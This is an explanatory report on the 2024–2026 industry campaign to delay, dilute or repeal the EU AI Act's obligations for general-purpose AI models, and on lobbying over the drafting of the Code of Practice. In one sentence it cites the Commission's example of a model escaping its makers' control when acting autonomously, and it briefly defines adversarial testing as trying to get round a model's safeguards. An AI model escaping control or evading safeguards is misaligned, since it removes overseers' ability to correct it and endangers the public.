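# The industry campaign to delay the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models

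## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and from when

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the world's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It bans certain practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT. In 2024 and 2025, AI developers, trade associations and the heads of some large European companies pressed the Commission to soften, pause or delay parts of the Act. Their reasons included missing guidance, the cost of compliance, and the claim that the science of AI risk, and of testing models for it, was too unsettled to build rules on.

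The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and oversees their application. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, amend and jointly adopt those proposals. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

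### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes AI systems, which people use, such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications, from general-purpose AI models, which can be built into many such systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the model is released, but excludes models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. The company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market is its provider, and a company that builds a product on it is a downstream provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that under the Commission's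 July 2025 guidelines, a slimmed-down variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it was made from met the definition.

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems separately from general-purpose models. The Commission's overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, the last of which is illegal. The high-risk level covers uses that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks CVs, scores exams or rates a borrower's credit, and safety components in transport networks and robot-assisted surgery. These rules depend on how a system is used, while the rules for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do, before anyone has settled on a use for it. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's model, the firm is responsible for the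 tool and the other company for the model.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as systemic only if it is tied specifically to what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities". Those are capabilities that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they do harm, or could do "reasonably foreseeable" harm, to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society at large. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act include the examples that a model might lower the barriers to developing chemical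 or biological weapons, escape its makers' control when it acts autonomously, or spread discrimination or disinformation on a large scale.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" matter for the later dispute because they extend the definition to harm that nobody has yet observed, provided that someone could reasonably see it coming. Even if no model has yet helped anyone build a weapon, the definition can still be met. Whether it is met remains open to argument, because the Act defines risk in general as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the probability of an unprecedented event is hard to estimate. Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but doesn't specify how much evidence makes an effect reasonably foreseeable.

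Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to the group if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total has these capabilities. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion.

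Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, but a company can calculate it without resolving disputes about benchmarks. The presumption also shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a provider may contest the presumption by demonstrating from its model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its size.

Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The Commission's questions and answers give reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that extends what it can do) as reasons a smaller model might qualify. The Commission must also amend the thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware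 make them outdated.

### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
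- adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights-holders have reserved their works;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the documentation duties in the first two items unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

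Few of the duties in this list depend on whether advanced AI is dangerous. A company can describe how it trained a model, or summarise its training data, without a theory of catastrophic risk. Objections to Article 53 therefore had to rest mostly on other grounds, such as trade secrets, copyright or paperwork. Claims that the science is unsettled apply mainly to the added duties in Article 55.

Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or to get round its safeguards, and providers must document the results. Providers must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" from the model's development, release or use, and secure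 the model against cyberattack. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 3(49), serious incidents include a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists an earlier duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists or will exist.

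*Recital 114* in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, calls for the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A provider that began to look for dangerous capabilities only after releasing a model would not meet that aim.

On a natural reading, "state of the art" in the evaluation clause means the best methods available at the time, so a provider who uses the best tests of 2025 complies in 2025, even if those tests later look crude. On that reading, the immaturity of the science is a reason to expect less of the evaluations, but hardly a reason to suspend the duty. However, "standardised protocols" implies that such protocols already exist, and a company could fairly ask which ones the lawmakers had in mind. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers "state of the art" or "model evaluation".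 The Act left the detail to a code of practice.

### The compromise of December 2023

This arrangement stems from a dispute late in the negotiations. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each proposed some. The Council adopted its position that December, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. By autumn the negotiators were working on a tiered scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy then opposed the scheme and called for self-regulation, under pressure from their domestic AI companies, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) revealed their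 informal paper, which asked for codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. According to TechInformed, which drew on a Reuters report, the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and said the inherent risks of AI lay in its applications rather than in the technology. The deal of December 2023 gave them part of what they wanted. Binding duties survived, and Agence Europe judged at the time that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". But according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act*, the deal also let providers of models with systemic risk rely on codes of practice until European standards arrived. The Commission's own explanation, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act nearing the finish line*, gave the AI Office the task of "drawing up codes of practice to detail out rules". The talks took place behind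 closed doors, so the link between the three governments' codes of conduct and the final codes of practice is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The November paper made an early argument related to the later ones about unsettled science. At least in the passages the press quoted, it objected that the rules were untried and aimed at the wrong target, which is a weaker claim than that large-scale risks from advanced models lacked evidence.

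### How the Code of Practice and standards work

Under Article 53(4), a provider can show that it meets its duties in three ways. It can follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by the European standards bodies. This gives it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the provider can rely on a code of practice drawn up under Article 56. Otherwise, it can show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

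A code of practice is a weaker instrument than a harmonised standard because it helps a provider demonstrate compliance but carries no presumption of conformity. Signing it is voluntary. A company that declines must still meet all the obligations in Article 53 and, if its model carries systemic risk, those in Article 55, but it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

The code eventually appeared in July 2025, after independent experts had taken it through several contested drafts. It contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. Providers can sign part of the code, but the European Commission warns in its *General FAQ* that a provider who opts out of a chapter cannot use the code to help demonstrate compliance on that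 subject. Marcelin and Apraxine expected harmonised standards to supplement the code "in a few years", so during the campaign it was the only detailed guide of its kind.

A company that disliked Article 55 would have needed a new law to change it. But the code of practice was still unwritten when the Act entered into force, and Article 56 allowed providers to help write it.

### The original timetable

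The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) records. Its parts then came into application in stages, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* preserves in the original wording. The bans came first, on 2 February 2025. For the two regimes that concern the later campaign, the plan looked like this:

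| Date | General-purpose AI models | High-risk AI systems (original dates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice due | No change |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models | Rules begin for the bodies that will assess systems; providers have no high-risk duties yet |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to investigate and fine begin | Duties begin for systems in the listed sensitive fields |
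| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The timetable for models already contained two grace periods. Under one, providers had to comply from August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little to compel them. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* corrected widespread reports that the AI Office's investigative powers would apply in full from August 2025. The dates differ because the duties are in Chapter V, which Article 113 brought forward to that month, while the investigative powers are in Chapter IX, which kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. Article 113 also expressly delayed Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, until that date.

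The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists requests for information, access to a model to evaluate it, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, as the strongest measure, a request to withdraw or recall the model.

The other grace period covered older models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that special rules apply to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Their deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the official record of the Regulation. A model released in July 2025 therefore had two years to comply, while one released that September had to comply at once.

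Under Article 113, the duties applied from August 2025 whether or not the code was finished. The code was due in May, which would have given providers three months with it before the duties began. It missed that deadline, but the August date did not change. If the code had failed altogether, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to write its own common rules.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 at the earliest, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. During the campaign, though, the original dates applied, and they made the two regimes easy to confuse. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, the same month the Commission could begin enforcing the year-old duties for general-purpose models. Complaints about late standards were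 similarly ambiguous, because the high-risk regime relies on harmonised standards and has no code of practice to use until they arrive. A call to "stop the clock" on the AI Act could therefore mean different things, depending on which articles its signatories had in mind.

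## What companies asked for and the reasons they gave

In 2025, the European Commission received appeals to postpone deadlines in the AI Act, to lighten some of its obligations and, from Meta, to remove the rules for general-purpose models altogether. A single document often gave several reasons for one request, so identifying the reason the request depended on takes some care.

### Five requests

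Nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on certain obligations in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Stopping the clock means changing the law so that obligations apply from a later date. A grace period keeps the original date, but either the obligations are not enforced for a time or products already on the market are exempt. The Digital Omnibus proposal contained both later dates and grace periods, which the law firm Cooley (2025) lists separately in its summary.

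Dilution weakens an obligation without changing its date. The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2025) wanted this in November 2025, when it regretted that the Commission's proposal had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. A company can also refuse to sign the Code of Practice, which requires no action by lawmakers. Meta did this in July 2025, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports. Repeal removes the obligation from the Act.

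The differences are easier to see with an invented company that releases a new model on 1 September 2026. The model was trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, three times the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The dates in the table follow the original timetable, but the length of each delay and the new threshold are only examples.

| Request | What the company owes on 1 September 2026 | What the Commission can do that day |
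|---|---|---|
| None granted | All duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Investigate, order changes and fine |
| Stop the clock until August 2027 | Nothing yet under either article | Nothing yet |
| Grace period: no enforcement until August 2027 | All duties in both articles | Neither investigate nor fine |
| Dilution: threshold raised to 10^26 | Article 53 duties only, unless the Commission designates the model | Enforce Article 53 |
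| Refusing to sign the Code | All duties in both articles, with compliance shown some other way | Investigate, order changes and fine |
| Repeal of the general-purpose rules | Nothing under either article | Act only on other grounds, such as the high-risk rules for products built on the model |

On that day, a "stop-the-clock" delay and a repeal would have the same effect on the company. The effects would differ from August 2027, when the delay would end. A grace period for existing products would not help the company with this new model, but it would help with models it had released before August 2025, which otherwise have to comply by August 2027.

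### Five reasons

The simplest reason given for a delay is that guidance is missing. On this view, companies can't reliably follow a rule until someone has written down how. This readiness argument justifies a delay only until the guidance is out and companies have had time to absorb it.

Companies also argued that compliance costs too much or harms Europe's competitiveness. A duty that is too expensive in 2026 will probably still be too expensive in 2028, so this is a better argument for weakening or repealing the obligations than for delaying them. The exception is when a company expects something, such as a published standard, to make compliance cheaper in the meantime.

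Some companies objected on legal grounds that the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, goes beyond the Act. That may be a good reason to rewrite the Code or decline to sign it, but it is not a reason to postpone the Act, whose obligations apply to companies whether or not they sign the Code.

The last two reasons concern the science, and together they make up the immaturity argument. The first is that nobody has established the risk, since the large-scale harms the Act is meant to prevent may never happen, or may not come from general-purpose models. The second is that nobody can yet measure the risk reliably, even if it is real. A company that doubts the risk can argue for narrowing or repealing the systemic-risk duties, while one that doubts only the tests can argue for a lighter evaluation duty, or for a delay until better tests exist, though nobody can say when that will be. The two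 claims are also somewhat in tension, because a clean result from an unreliable test is weak evidence that the risk is absent.

Both claims bear mainly on Article 55 and hardly touch the paperwork duties in Article 53.

### Taking a reason away

An appeal rests on a particular reason if the request would no longer follow from the rest of the document once that reason had been dealt with. For example, a company might ask for a delay because no guide exists. The request rests on the missing guide if nothing in the document would support a delay had the guide come out last year. If the company's other grounds would still support the same request, the missing guide was at most a supporting point.

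A request can have two reasons, each strong enough to support it alone. Removing either one still leaves the request supported, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither mattered. The test should therefore also be run in reverse, by keeping one reason and removing all the others to see how much of the request it supports. Even then, the test covers only what a document argues. A company may give the reason it thinks will persuade rather than its actual motive, and its submission won't reveal that.

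The readiness and immaturity arguments are hard to separate when a standard is late. Suppose a committee cannot finish its chapter on testing because researchers disagree about which tests work. A company that asks to wait for the standard is making the readiness argument, but it is also making the immaturity argument, because the standard is late due to unsettled science.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

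- The drafters' own account of the delay. A shortage of staff or a quarrel over scope points to readiness, and a dispute over whether a test measures anything points to immaturity.
- Which chapters are late. If those on record-keeping and paperwork are as late as those on measurement, unsettled science can't be the whole explanation.
- Whether a stopgap would satisfy the company. If it would accept an interim guide to the best methods available, it lacks a document. If it answers that no document could help, its complaint is about the science.

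In 2025, industry groups mostly blamed procedure for the late high-risk standards. *Digital simplification package* (2025), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, attributed the lateness to the breadth of the law and to Europe's particular priorities, which meant that drafters often had to start from scratch instead of adapting international standards. The *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a delay of at least 24 months and blamed "the complexity of the consensus-building process". Experts can be slow to reach consensus because they disagree about the science, but neither paper gives that as a reason.

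### Waiting for a guide

In autumn 2025 the Commission invited evidence on how to simplify the EU's digital laws, with a deadline of 14 October (European Commission, 2025). The replies fed into the debate over the Digital Omnibus. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, quotes CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta as examples of a common demand for delay. The quotations are genuine, but the three organisations ask for different things in them.

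In its response to the consultation, CCIA Europe (2025) called delaying the Act its "first priority". It wanted companies to have at least 12 months between the publication of the guidance, codes or standards they needed and the start of their obligations. It argued that crucial documents would not be ready before mid-2026, while key provisions would apply from August 2026. It had called for a suspension on similar grounds in June, Isalia Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe.

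CCIA Europe makes many other complaints about the Act in its submission and proposes a remedy for each. It wants the Commission to align definitions that overlap with those in data protection law, and it wants one impact assessment to be enough where two cover the same ground. It objects that Recital 106 extends EU copyright law beyond the EU's borders, and asks for the relevant parts to be deleted. None of these complaints is an argument for delay. The request for delay rests on readiness, since its stated reason would not have applied if the missing documents had existed. In the section on the AI Act, CCIA Europe does not claim that systemic risks are unproven or that evaluation is unreliable.

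For general-purpose models, though, much of the guidance was already available. The transparency code that CCIA Europe described as late is for Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a separate document, published in July 2025. If the 12 months ran from that date, they would end in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's power to fine was due to begin anyway. In that case, CCIA Europe was asking the EU to suspend, for about nine more months, duties that were already in force. If the 12 months ran instead from the publication of harmonised standards for these models, the wait could have lasted years. CCIA Europe did not specify in its submission which it meant.

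In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE asked for a delay of only the high-risk rules, until at least 12 months after the relevant harmonised standards were published. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both quote the sentence making this request from its consultation submission. The delay would be automatic, so if a standard was published on 2 July 2026, its requirement would apply from 2 July 2027. DIGITALEUROPE cited internal estimates from the standards committee that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. It also cited a precedent from 2020, when the EU postponed its medical devices rules by one year. AmCham EU's *Digital Omnibus*, a paper from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, made the same 12-month request for the high-risk rules.

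This is the readiness argument, and the gap it described was real. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (March 2026) also recorded delays to the standards and compliance tools for high-risk AI. But DIGITALEUROPE concedes in a footnote that companies may demonstrate compliance by other methods when no standard exists, though with more effort. A missing standard therefore makes compliance more expensive and less certain, but not legally impossible, so the readiness argument is partly about cost. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to abolish the Act's stopgap, the Commission's power to write "common specifications" when standards are late, because it thought the mere possibility of such specifications discouraged companies from working on the standards themselves. It wanted the law to wait for the standards bodies to finish their work.

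DIGITALEUROPE's main request on general-purpose models was to exempt those already on the market from most of the new duties until their makers changed them enough to count as new models. The exemption would have had no end date. A model released in July 2025, which under the Act has to comply fully by August 2027, would have needed only a copyright policy and a training summary. The stated reason was mainly cost. DIGITALEUROPE feared that companies would withdraw old models when compliance cost more than the models were worth. It did not base this request on missing standards or immature evaluation methods. The same paper also calls for greater independence for the officials who will carry out external evaluations of models with systemic risk, which suggests that DIGITALEUROPE saw some value in such evaluations.

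### Pausing in order to repeal

In a submission filed on the last day of the consultation, Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act "so that it may be reformed". For general-purpose models, Meta recommended removing Chapter V, which contains Articles 53 and 55.

The reasons given for the pause are reasons for the reforms it is meant to make possible. Those reforms don't strictly require a pause, since the Parliament and the Council can amend a law while it applies. Meta also argues for a pause on grounds of competitiveness, saying it would give lawmakers time without the EU "falling behind in the global AI race".

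Meta argues for repeal with nearly all of the five reasons. It puts the cost at millions of euros per model release and "tens of full-time technical staff", without showing how it reached the figures. It reports that only 20% of founders expect the Act to have a positive impact. It also raises a version of the legal-scope objection, against the Commission's template for training summaries rather than the Code. It makes both parts of the immaturity argument, saying that the systemic risks that prompted the rules "have not materialised" and that the field has no consensus on the metrics or thresholds for evaluating advanced models. Its underlying objection is one of principle and falls outside the five reasons: the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. France, Germany and Italy had said much the same in November 2023.

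Meta's request would stand even if the missing standards were published, because Meta says the rules have structural faults that guidance cannot fix. Besides objecting to the cost, it opposes the rules on principle and claims that the duties do little for safety.

Meta's case would suffer more without the argument that the science is immature. Meta lists four basic flaws in the rules: they duplicate regulation of the model and the product, they use technical measures unrelated to risk, they depend on "standardised" methods that don't exist, and they demand things that current AI science makes infeasible. If researchers had demonstrated the risks and agreed on how to measure them, the third flaw would largely disappear, and so would much of the fourth. Meta could still ask for repeal because of duplication and cost, but its case would be much weaker, since a proven danger in the models themselves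 is about the best argument for regulating them.

Doubts about the maturity of evaluation methods might justify softening or suspending the evaluation duty in Article 55. But Meta's proposal would also abolish the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary, which those doubts can't justify.

Meta's complaint about Article 55's "standardised protocols" is hard to classify. Meta objects that the Act requires compliance with standards "still the subject of ongoing scientific research". This is partly an argument about readiness, because the protocols are missing. But Meta attributes their absence to disagreement within the field and rejects guidance as a solution, so the complaint belongs mainly with the immaturity argument. By contrast, a document could resolve Meta's complaint about incident reporting, which is that international standards bodies offer no guidance on severity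 or reporting deadlines. Meta proposes that those bodies and regulators define both.

Meta, much like DIGITALEUROPE, wants the rules for high-risk systems suspended until standards and guidance are in place. The Commission's November 2025 proposal largely met this request by tying the dates for those rules to the readiness of standards. In December, Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) dismissed the changes as "limited adjustments", and in February 2026 The Irish Times (2026) reported that the company still wanted the Act paused and rethought. Meta's persistence is consistent with missing standards never having been its main reason for seeking a delay, although the proposal also did not meet its central demand, the removal of Chapter V.

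## Lobbying over the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

Many of the companies and associations that asked for a delay had first spent months lobbying over the Code of Practice, which they could still influence without new legislation. According to one insider, they fought hardest over copyright, an issue that doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is or how well it can be tested.

### How the Code was written

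The AI Office handed the drafting to 13 independent experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office had selected the experts for their experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests".

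The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists about 1,000 participating stakeholders from companies, universities, civil society and national governments. The Commission's later questions and answers on the Code put the number above 1,400, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Participants could send written comments and attend the working groups' meetings. Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

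The timetable was tight. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions before it closed in September 2024. The experts published a first draft on 14 November, received 354 written comments on it, and published a second on 19 December. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond, a period that included Christmas. The experts warned them that some passages might be unchanged only because no one had revised them yet.

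The third draft arrived on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it had 18 commitments, down from 21 in the second draft, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the Commission then missed the 2 May deadline for the final Code after several stakeholders asked for more time to stay involved. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the obligations began.

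### The dispute over access

In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. Campaigners thought the imbalance favoured the developers. The fullest statement of their case is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl at the end of April 2025. It also disclosed Google's complaint.

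The two groups reported that 15 US companies, nearly half of those on the invitation list, could attend the workshops for model providers. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the larger meetings, they could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to a speaker only with emojis. They submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted on one another's, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular.

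Google and the campaigners were counting different things. A few dozen model providers among 1,000 participants are outnumbered and would lose a vote on which questions to take. But the chairs wrote the text, and participants did not vote on it, so a company that can explain its objection to the chairs in a small meeting has an advantage that a headcount doesn't show.

Holding separate workshops for providers was sensible because they would have to carry out the measures and knew best what was feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. The greater problem was that outsiders could not respond to what providers said there. In December 2024 the Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants, but sources told Corporate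 Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that nobody distributed them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said that by then the organisers were telling participants that only minor changes were possible.

The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* for Euronews. This account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe dedicated workshops for model providers.

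In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also alleged, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. But the piece is an opinion article, and they don't name the companies or say when the meetings took place.

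The April investigation draws on confidential papers that companies and trade associations had sent to governments, which are good evidence of what the industry wanted. Its interviews are weaker evidence. Most were with people from civil society, several of them anonymous, and the investigation includes no account of the closed workshops from a chair or model provider. The two groups that published it campaign against corporate lobbying. They published before the final text existed, so their finding that the industry had secured a much weaker Code applies to the third draft. At least one of their comparisons between drafts is also wrong, as the copyright text shows.

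### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The campaigners' second complaint was about the consultants who helped run the process. Bertuzzi (2024) had reported in July 2024, in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, that outside contractors would manage the drafting. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank.

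All three had links to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone was helping French firms adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Accenture, which sells services built on the large US companies' technology, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of the think tank, each paying €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

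Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the contractors handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went into the drafting. Summarising comments gave the contractors some opportunity to influence the text, because a summary can leave things out, but the investigation contains no example of their doing so. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the contractors' own interests as consultants.

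On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, and that EU rules required the Commission to reject such bidders. They had a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups also said the Commission had not answered follow-up questions from their investigation. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

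### Copyright and the burden of proof

In a paper that the investigators obtained, BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the Code because it affected the data collection that general-purpose AI models depend on. The companies need enormous amounts of text and images for training and often cannot or will not say where all of it came from.

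Under a 2019 EU directive, a company may copy works to mine them for data if it has lawful access and the owner has not reserved that right. If the owner has reserved it, the company needs permission. These conditions are relatively easy to check for web pages that the company's own software collects, but much harder for a dataset that somebody else assembled.

The first draft of the Code required "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a provider contracted for such a dataset, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024). Under the second draft, a provider would make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the seller of a private dataset about its copyright status and how the seller had obtained it, then examine whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, the provider would check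 the dataset's description and random samples. It would also keep records of these steps, although smaller companies would not have to document their own assessments.

Google and Microsoft objected in their lobbying papers that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". Normally an author who sues has to show that the company infringed the copyright, but Google and Microsoft claimed that the measures would require the company to show that it had not.

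The objection overstates what the draft required. Signatories would have had to show the AI Office that they had made reasonable efforts, and the draft expressly ruled out any duty to check datasets work by work. It also left copyright law unchanged, so an author who sued would still have had to prove the case. The companies may have worried, more practically, that if a developer recorded finding pirated novels in a dataset it had sampled, the record would greatly help a novelist who sued.

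Authors thought the burden of proof already wrongly fell on them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that companies had used writers' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". Because training data is mostly secret, writers are at a serious disadvantage in proving this.

### How the wording changed

Two copyright measures changed a great deal between December 2024 and March 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) contains the later wording. Peukert and Castets-Renard led the work on the copyright section. A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically, and robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not collect.

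| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Signatories commit to "undertaking a copyright due diligence" when they contract for a dataset | Signatories make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the crawlers that gathered the data obeyed robots.txt |
| Access to protected works | Signatories make reasonable efforts "to ensure that they have lawful access to copyright-protected content" | Signatories will "not circumvent effective technological measures", such as paywalls, when they crawl the web |

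Suppose a developer acquires a large collection of books from a data broker who has no permission from the authors. Under the second draft, the developer would have asked about the books' copyright status and, if the answers were unconvincing, opened some of the files. Under the third, it could check the broker's website to see whether the broker's crawlers respected robots.txt. A broker who had crawled a piracy site could truthfully claim that its crawlers complied if the site's robots.txt contained no restrictions.

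Peukert and Castets-Renard said their text kept the core of the earlier drafts in simpler form. That is fair for some measures but not for this one, which covers far less than before. In *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the law firm Slaughter and May, which was not campaigning, also described the change as a limitation of scope. The final Code dropped the check on third-party datasets, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though copyright law still applies to such datasets.

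The change on lawful access is less clearly a concession to industry. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends users' rights in copyright law, observed in February that the lawful access measure had been one of the most contested of the second round. But in April COMMUNIA welcomed the new wording, because it had feared that the old one would produce conflicting readings of what "lawful" access means. The campaign group Open Future, which the investigators cite, pointed out that under the narrower text, downloading pirated books would fall outside the Code.

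As another example, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrongly state that a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a mere promise of reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The second draft had two measures, one to keep the model from reproducing its training material and one to ban infringing uses in the terms of service. The third draft merged them under one heading. It weakened the first from "best efforts" to prevent the problem to "reasonable efforts" to mitigate it, and kept the ban but exempted open-source models from it.

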